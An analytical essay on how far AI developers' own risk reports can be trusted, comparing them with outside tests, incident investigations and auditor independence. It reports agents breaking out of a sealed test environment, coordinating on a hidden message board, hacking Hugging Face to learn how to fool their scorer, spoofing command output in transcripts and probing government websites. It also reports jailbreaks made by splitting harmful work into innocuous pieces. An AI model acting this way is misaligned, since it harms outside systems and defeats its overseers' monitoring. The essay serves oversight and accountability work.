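Anthropic's 26 per cent figure is compatible with the two rejections. If a project consists of nine engineering jobs and one decision about what to study, and an AI leads the nine jobs while a person makes the decision, an index that counts jobs will show 90 per cent automation. An AI left to do the whole project may still produce nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could work without researchers, while Anthropic's index measures how much work agents take over when researchers are still involved. Both results matter to someone worried about AI speeding up its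 own development.

The tests also used different models. Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of its strongest public model, Fable 5, to do frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it properly. The restriction may be a sensible precaution, but it also prevents outsiders from using the most relevant model to check the company's most important claim about itself.

In July OpenAI advertised that Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. If a model can save a frontier developer several weeks, that is evidence about its ability to accelerate AI research, and it belongs in the document about risk at least as much as in the advertisement.

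Anthropic's risk reports receive a different kind of outside check, in which a reviewer reads the company's argument and evidence. METR, for example, reviewed the section on automated research and saw material that was not in the public version. Such a reviewer can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow, or object that the public text leaves out something important. But the reviewer and the company look at largely the same evidence, so their agreement shouldn't count as two separate measurements.

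### Which way do the errors run?

The cases differ too much for anyone to calculate an average error, as Cochrane's reviewers did for drug trials.

| Subject | Company's position | Outside result | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, cyber skill | A leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Supports exploiting, unclear on finding | Different tasks, two checkpoints |
| Astra, cyber skill | Critical | Solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run | Simulation without human defenders |
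| Astra, staying in scope | Better than Sol | Worse than Sol | Different tasks, unequal skill |
| Biology, mid-2025 models | Serious help to novices not ruled out | No significant gain on the main outcome | Wide interval, different question |
| Claude, AI research | Leads 26% of Anthropic's work | Two papers rejected | Different model and measure |

There are slight signs that outside tests mostly agree with the companies' own on cyber skill but are much less favorable on whether a model stays within its limits, where there was one outside test to compare. GPT-5.5 also fits this pattern, since AISI's experts needed only six hours to get past all of its refusals. We would expect this pattern given the incentives of a closed-model developer.

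The evidence for this pattern is thin, resting mainly on two OpenAI models and one government institute. The biology trial instead suggests that companies are more worried than the results from mid-2025 models would justify. Outside testers also look hardest for failures of control, so they will tend to find more of them than the developer did, even when the developer has been honest.

Outsiders also make errors, in both directions, so they aren't automatically right when they disagree with a company. AISI expected Zero Energy to last well beyond 2026. The experts and forecasters surveyed before the biology trial predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the main tasks, about five times the true figure. Most of the people whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but the agents didn't.

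None of the five pairs in the table meets all the conditions for a fair comparison. In the best-controlled comparisons, a single tester compared its own results. AISI ran two checkpoints of Mythos Preview through one exercise, and METR scored one set of Sol's runs in three ways. Both comparisons produced large differences that can't be due to conflicting interests between testers. So when a developer's figure differs from an outsider's by a similar amount, a reader can't yet tell how much of the gap is due to the developer's interests.

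## How reliable are companies' reports of attacks and incidents?

Companies' reports of attacks are harder to check than test results because an attack can't be rerun. Often only the attacker, the victim and the company whose model was used saw any of it, and the company controls most of what an outsider would need to check its report. It holds the logs and decides whom to name as the attacker, usually based on evidence it keeps private so that other attackers can't learn how it caught this one. It also chooses when to report the attack, and by then the victim may have deleted its own records.

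Outsiders can check a company's report of an attack or incident if they have independent evidence. If the company publishes technical indicators, such as the internet addresses of the attackers' servers or the digital fingerprints of their files, others can search their own systems for them. Victims can confirm that a break-in happened and what was stolen. Some attacks also leave public traces, for instance in web archives or in the notes that software makers publish when they fix a flaw.

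Critics tend not to distinguish between reports that are late, incomplete or wrong. Showing that a report was wrong is much harder than showing that it was late, because it requires separate evidence about the event rather than the date the company found out about it.

### An espionage campaign that only one company described

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September,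 and over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts and notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

Anthropic claimed that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself, and gave two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a system, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it.

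Security researchers objected to Anthropic's report within days. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, so other companies had nothing to look for in their own records. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Some people saw a political motive. When Senator Chris Murphy cited the attack as a reason to regulate AI urgently, Yann LeCun replied that Murphy was falling for a campaign for regulatory capture.

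Anthropic also named no victims and didn't explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. It may have had good reasons for some of these omissions. Victims of espionage usually want privacy, and the hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, whose traces would also appear on many systems the group hadn't attacked. The addresses of the hackers' servers would still have been useful, and security companies routinely publish them.

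The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't define what it was counting. Measured by time, people did at most 14 per cent of the work in its two examples. But they chose the targets, decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, and approved which data to take, so they made most of the decisions that mattered.

Anthropic could see only what the hackers did through Claude, not the hours they spent building the software around it or checking its results. There was a lot to check, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that didn't work. The human share of the whole operation was therefore probably larger than Anthropic estimated.

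Anthropic thought the pace of the requests proved that the AI was working autonomously. A pace of several requests a second does show that software was sending them, but an ordinary script can do that too. (The first version of the announcement put the pace at thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands in total, often several a second.)

No victim is known to have publicly confirmed the account. Later events have made it more believable but have not confirmed it. By the summer of 2026, AISI had watched models complete long simulated attacks unaided, and OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company with nobody directing them. Tentler's doubt about what models can do is therefore less persuasive now, although those models were newer than any the hackers had in September 2025. Beaumont's complaint about the missing evidence remains just as valid.

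Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results is probably the most trustworthy part of its report, since it made both the attack and the product look less impressive. The same goes for the admission that a simple lie got past Claude's training. The claim to have documented several "firsts" is more convenient for the company.

### A ransomware figure that outsiders could check

Alarming claims about AI and hacking also come from companies that sell protection. In April 2025, researchers from MIT's Sloan business school and Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for managing cyber risk, published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. They examined about 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They attributed about 80 per cent of recent attacks to groups that used AI.

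Even if this had been right, it would not have shown that the attacks were "AI-driven", as the paper's subtitle called them. Under this rule, all of a gang's attacks could count if it had once used a chatbot to polish a threatening email.

Beaumont, who tracks many of these gangs, said the paper credited almost every major one with using AI and offered no evidence for it. He pointed out that it even included Emotet, malware that was long past its peak. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, ridiculed the method. MIT took the paper off its website around the start of November 2025 and said it was being revised after recent comments. The withdrawal is an admission that the paper needed work, but not a formal finding of error, since MIT didn't say which claims it now thought were wrong.

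Safe Security clearly stood to gain from alarm about AI attacks, and so did Anthropic, which ended its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But critics were much better placed to check the ransomware paper. Ransomware gangs boast about their victims on public websites and leave copies of their software behind, so Beaumont had his own records to compare with the paper. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have comparable records of GTG-1002, so Anthropic's report would probably still stand even if it were wrong.

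The ransomware paper had also been public for about half a year before the criticism became widely known, so even a claim that outsiders can check may go unchecked for a long time.

### The Hugging Face breach

Outsiders know far more about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

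Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says in its technical report that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies identified the same culprit from separate records, which is much better evidence than either company's word.

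Companies other than OpenAI have also published evidence of the incident. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, which the company matched with its own platform logs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that release notes from JFrog, which makes the software the agents exploited to get out, credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

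On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and an outside team published another. The team had two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

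| Account | Period | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Its platform logs and the recovered actions | Events inside OpenAI |
| Wijk and colleagues | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the message board | OpenAI's safeguards and response |
| OpenAI | April to late July | Its internal records | Little raw evidence for readers to examine |

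OpenAI's report is incomplete partly because of what the company chose to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and any code, while Hugging Face had published specific code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues filled in some of this by quoting the agents' messages and reasoning and explaining that the instructions had told each agent to use only one specified flaw.

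The two August reports agree on much, and both trace the trouble to tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

They disagree about what the agents were after. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answer to any task, so they had little need to steal one. The agents' written reasoning showed instead that they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work, notice the shortcut and fail them. In this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. (OpenAI had apparently never switched on the check they were worried about.)

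These explanations overlap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists finding solutions among the agents' other reasons, and OpenAI mentions attempts to deceive the scorer. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably think of the attack as a theft of exam answers, which a company can deal with by securing the answers. Agents that try to falsify the record of their actions are harder to deal with, because investigators need that record afterwards.

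OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues disagree most sharply about whether agents affected the logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had made it look as if it ran one command while running another. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious trials like this one, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

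Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts it gave the investigators, but OpenAI doesn't say in its report that they do. OpenAI could have addressed the discrepancy, because it reviewed the outside team's report before publication under an agreement that let it remove confidential information. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report in advance. OpenAI's statement on this point is the part of its account most likely to be inaccurate.

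The transcripts were so long that the outside team left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers admit they might not have noticed if it misled them. They also couldn't question the other model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

They were more successful in testing whether OpenAI had given them a selective sample. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for use of the message board. The team then took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the transcript that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Outsiders can rarely measure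 how much a company has left out, but they could use this method again.

### What only OpenAI could report

OpenAI is the only source for the facts most damaging to its management. It dates the first message between agents to 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity knocked a server offline, and responders discovered that the agents had obtained administrator access to it. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

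Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on the warning signs. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could not have discovered most of it, but no outsider has checked whether it is complete. The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI, and the terms of their investigation excluded the company's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a proper investigation of this kind would examine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the company's remedies would work, and that it could take weeks or months.

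OpenAI's most reassuring statements therefore also went unchecked. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says the software and instructions it uses in its products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. These claims may well be right, but they come from tests that OpenAI designed after the event, when it knew what to look for, and it calls some of the results preliminary.

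OpenAI also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" arising from a rare combination of events. That may be true of the break-in itself, but the behaviour behind it was evidently not unusual. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to probe their surroundings over the course of one training run, and that their unauthorised communication became more serious. OpenAI's own researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

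### Traces in public web archives

Outsiders can sometimes find an incident without the company's help. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did this by searching the records of two public websites. One was Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. AI agents had used this feature to reach other websites, and the archive had kept the requests.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. One was a crude hacking attempt, which failed. The agents seem to have been looking for school statistics. Their requests matched a question, in a web research test published by Google, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial harassment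 or bullying.

More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those fitted this question. Transluce concluded that the agents appeared to come from OpenAI. The tag alone can't prove this, since anyone can add one to a request and anyone can run Google's test, but there is no obvious reason for someone else to leave such a trail in an obscure archive.

Transluce was more cautious about Canada. The archive had recorded 899 requests to the national library on 28 May and 9 June, for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests looked like simple hacking attempts, apparently all unsuccessful. Cable and colleagues said the tactics and dates resembled activity they had already attributed to OpenAI, but they did not confidently attribute these attempts to it. They also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on many American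 sites, including those of the White House and several states. They found no evidence in these records that an agent had obtained anything that wasn't already public.

OpenAI confirmed less than this. It disclosed on 25 September that its agents had accessed public information from the Census Bureau and on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). It said it had found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to private information. It was still reviewing Transluce's report and had not yet confirmed the attempt on the Department of Education. The department said it had found no effect on its website or databases.

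OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public websites, while Transluce called the activity it found rogue. Both descriptions could be fair, because the agents were looking up public facts, but some did so in ways no human researcher would. Transluce's method can miss activity too, because a web archive records only the requests that pass through it, not those that agents send directly to a site.

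### Slow to notice or slow to tell?

The time between an incident and its disclosure doesn't by itself show whether a developer delayed reporting, because the developer may not have discovered the incident immediately. For example, an incident involving a portal for Medicare, a public health-insurance programme, took place on 18 June 2026, and the notification came 84 days later, on 10 September. If the developer discovered the incident on 9 September, it reported it promptly but took almost twelve weeks to notice it. If it knew in June, it left the portal's operator unable to look for damage for twelve weeks. Distinguishing between these cases requires the date of discovery, which is usually in the developer's own files.

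OpenAI says it found evidence of its agents' involvement in the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public on 21 July. The delay was in detecting the activity, since the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and the warning signs went back to May. The Department of Education learned of the June activity on its website 100 days later, from Transluce rather than the developer.

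First accounts of incidents are often incomplete for innocent reasons. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how OpenAI revised its account in dated updates, which added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its next model, Astra, was not involved. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure as long as the company marks them openly, because readers can then see what it knew and when. This seems right, but a dated update can still leave something out. In August, OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July a different model, from the same family as Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own servers. The earlier statement was true of the attack on Hugging Face, but anyone who took it as reassurance about models related to Astra would have been mistaken.

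A company deserves more credit for disclosing an incident when it could have kept it secret. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had the name of OpenAI's server in its files, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. OpenAI's September disclosure came on the same day as Transluce's findings, some of which Transluce had already shown to OpenAI. OpenAI deserves more credit for disclosing the June alert that its staff dismissed, because it could probably have left that out without anyone noticing.

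By this standard, Anthropic deserves more credit for disclosing GTG-1002, because the public might never have learned of the campaign from anyone else. The lack of other sources also makes the details of Anthropic's report hard to verify.

Several other developers disclosed incidents of their own in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. ABC News reports that OpenAI later published six accounts of concerning behaviour by its models, along with a procedure for disclosing more. A developer that looks hard for such incidents and publishes them will have a longer record than one that doesn't look. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they admit therefore tends to penalise the more honest ones.

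## How independent are the outside assessors?

An assessor with access to a developer's records could often find out whether the company had hidden an incident or failed to notice it. The public would then have to trust the assessor, who may depend on the company for money, access or permission to publish. Only a few organisations do this work. The best known are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

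### Donors, clients and former colleagues

METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations, individuals and AISI, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it examines. This creates less dependence than a fee would, but if a company withdrew the free use, METR would have to pay for it or run fewer tests.

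Refusing company money is expensive for METR. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR must compete with frontier developers for staff who understand the latest safety research. It therefore needs generous donors, and people who give to an organisation that studies loss of control over AI presumably already worry about that risk. If sponsorship bias affects METR, it probably makes its conclusions more alarming. METR has nevertheless published reassuring conclusions, for example that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

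Apollo Research charges the parties it works for. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks for a fair market price, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates.

Apollo began under a non-profit sponsor and received philanthropic money, including $2,178,700 according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised money from venture investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, and it planned to sell them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Some of its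 customers could therefore be companies it evaluates. Its published rule against grants and investments doesn't obviously cover software sales. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved a board seat for an independent director who is allowed to put the mission first, and gave it to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now campaigns on AI safety. He is unlikely to be lenient towards OpenAI, but a company that receives a bad report might reasonably question his neutrality.

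Transluce is a non-profit that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, used to lead CAISI.

People move between the companies, the assessors and government. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI complaining that his team was becoming an advocacy arm, now works at METR. Former insiders know where to look for problems, but they may also go easy on friends or be unfair to an employer they left angrily. An assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI next year has a more direct reason to be lenient, and rules about shareholdings would not reveal it.

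Employees may also risk their jobs by talking to outside assessors. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. If Balesni is right that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, an assessor with every formal right to interview staff could still learn little from them.

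Commercial ties are clearest in the newest arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on an evaluation fee, so it may pass Anthropic's test. But it earns money when its clients adopt Claude, and a damaging report would hurt that business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators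 should have no other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess, a rule that Accenture would fail.

OpenAI's choice of Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, raises a similar difficulty. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives but thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

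### Who can hold back a finding

METR's early work shows that an outside assessment can mean little if the assessor can't publish. METR looked at GPT-4 and Claude before their release, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, that METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

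METR's position had improved greatly by October 2026, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and applies them to METR's own funding and relationships with developers, as well as to developers' secrets. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every tie is public, although METR promises to disclose any unresolved conflict of interest in the assessment it affects.

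The most detailed public terms come from OpenAI, which signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether the company's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors.

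Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also decides which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

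Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was off for two weeks in October. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report it. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

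Apollo's right to say that OpenAI is withholding something matters because readers can infer bad news from a company's silence only if they know it has something to withhold. The right is less useful if Apollo has to be so vague that readers can't tell a serious gap from a trivial one. OpenAI could also decline to confirm a few harmless facts, so that a refusal no longer looks suspicious.

The assessors are also limited in what they can investigate. OpenAI agreed to all four investigations in advance, and an assessor with complete freedom to examine one training run can't report on another. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of enough access to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", but the assessors can find such failures only in the areas OpenAI has agreed to.

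### Government testers

AISI is part of the British government, which funds it, so it doesn't need fees from developers, but it does need access to their models. When it examined GPT-5.5's safeguards, it could not properly test the final version and had no power to insist on doing so. A company unhappy with one report could offer less access for the next. The institute's staff know this, and it could influence how they write even if no company ever says it.

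AISI's research also depends on cooperation with the companies it tests. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". This probably gives AISI better evidence than it could get alone, but it also means that AISI works with a company whose models it tests. Because AISI helps to fund METR, readers shouldn't treat agreement between the two as agreement between unrelated assessors.

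Ministers can change what a government-run assessor looks for. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government that hopes AI will produce economic growth has its own interest in how dangerous AI appears.

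The US AI Safety Institute was established in 2023 under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new duties included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which could lead the agency to favor American models or judge Chinese ones too harshly. That is a reason to check its work, as with any interested party, but it doesn't show that any of its results are wrong.

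CAISI tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Stosz told the Associated Press (in an article republished by the Los Angeles Times) that the companies calling for outside scrutiny were not asking for more of it from CAISI, his former agency, but were setting their own terms and choosing their own evaluators. His new employer is one of those evaluators, so he was at least not arguing for his own side. Companies have a decent argument for preferring non-profits, because a president who calls AI risk a hoax appoints the people who run CAISI.

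### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. Existing models solved under 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent.

Epoch did not tell the public that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until the day of the o3 announcement, when it added an acknowledgement to its paper. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding either. It then emerged that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of them with their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

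Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch then set out what OpenAI owned and could see, and prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had memorised answers would do noticeably better on the problems OpenAI had than on those 50.

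Nobody has shown that the arrangement affected o3's score. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10 per cent. The gap between this and OpenAI's score could be due to differences between the two tests, which used different sets of problems, probably different amounts of computing power, and not quite the same model, though some people took it as proof of cheating. Epoch's lead mathematician had said in January that he personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that he couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had done its own evaluation.

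The secrecy about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and access to it did harm even if o3's score was right. A reader in December 2024 would have assumed that OpenAI had never seen the test, and so would have given o3's result more weight than it deserved. Some mathematicians might also have refused the work had they known who was paying. Disclosure would have done Epoch very little harm, though it might have lost the contract.

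Epoch AI's *Support us* now lists its clients, including xAI (model evaluations in 2025) and Anthropic (a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024), so readers can check for ties. For instance, Epoch's index later supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. The pilot two years earlier is unlikely to have influenced that result, but readers can discount it slightly if they wish.

### What happened when plants stopped paying their auditors

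Epoch's client owned the test. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, a company chooses and pays its own examiner, which gives the examiner a reason to please it. The company can exert this pressure without asking for a lenient report, because it can hire someone else next year and other examiners will notice who gets the work. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small, which makes them especially vulnerable to this pressure.

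The best evidence on how much assessors' independence matters comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that changed this system for a randomly chosen half.

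In that half, plants no longer picked their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams also made back-checks, returning unannounced to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported an implausible number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that about 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The effect held when the researchers compared reports by the same audit firm under both systems, so the firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it.

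The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The effect is modest, but the researchers had changed only the auditors' incentives, and the legal limits stayed the same.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also doesn't show that every auditor paid by its client is dishonest. Gujarat's auditors worked for very low fees and few had a reputation worth protecting, whereas an AI assessor known around the world has much more to lose from one bad report.

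### How much of this would work for AI?

Central payment would carry over most easily. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, though the estimate is very uncertain. Auditing five developers twice a year would cost around $10 million, roughly what Anthropic takes in each hour at its 2026 rate of revenue. If every large developer paid into a common fund, no assessor would owe its income to the company it was examining. But the assessors would then want to please whoever ran the fund.

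Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could do the same job. An expert in biological weapons can't replace Apollo's specialists in deceptive models. If a field had only two qualified teams, random assignment would still prevent a company from dropping the one that had criticised it, but the company would know in advance which two teams to stay on good terms with.

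It may be easier to randomize the evidence. An assessor could examine a random sample of training runs, test results or conversation logs instead of accepting the company's selection. The METR and Redwood team did something similar in the Hugging Face investigation when it used random messages to measure how many transcripts were missing.

Back-checks would need a second assessor, which could be AISI or another public body, to repeat part of the first one's work. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and the second team would have to see the same secrets, which increases the risk of a leak. Technology can reduce that risk. Brundage and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic and AISI used secure hardware that protected the test from the developer and the model from the tester, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

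A back-check in Gujarat could also establish the right answer, because a chimney's dust emissions are measurable. A second AI assessor can check whether the first ran its tests and scored them as it claimed, but it usually can't establish how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to design. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat presumably because plants feared what the regulator would do with them. An honest report on an AI company will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

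### Four levels of assurance

Some audits deserve much more confidence than others, even when the same assessor does them. To show these differences, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. An audit's level is higher when the auditor has more access and relies less on what the company tells it.

| Level | Access | Time | What it can still miss | When it might be feasible |
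|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Months | Problems in unsampled areas, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
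| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and power to examine any process or decision | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all hardware, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

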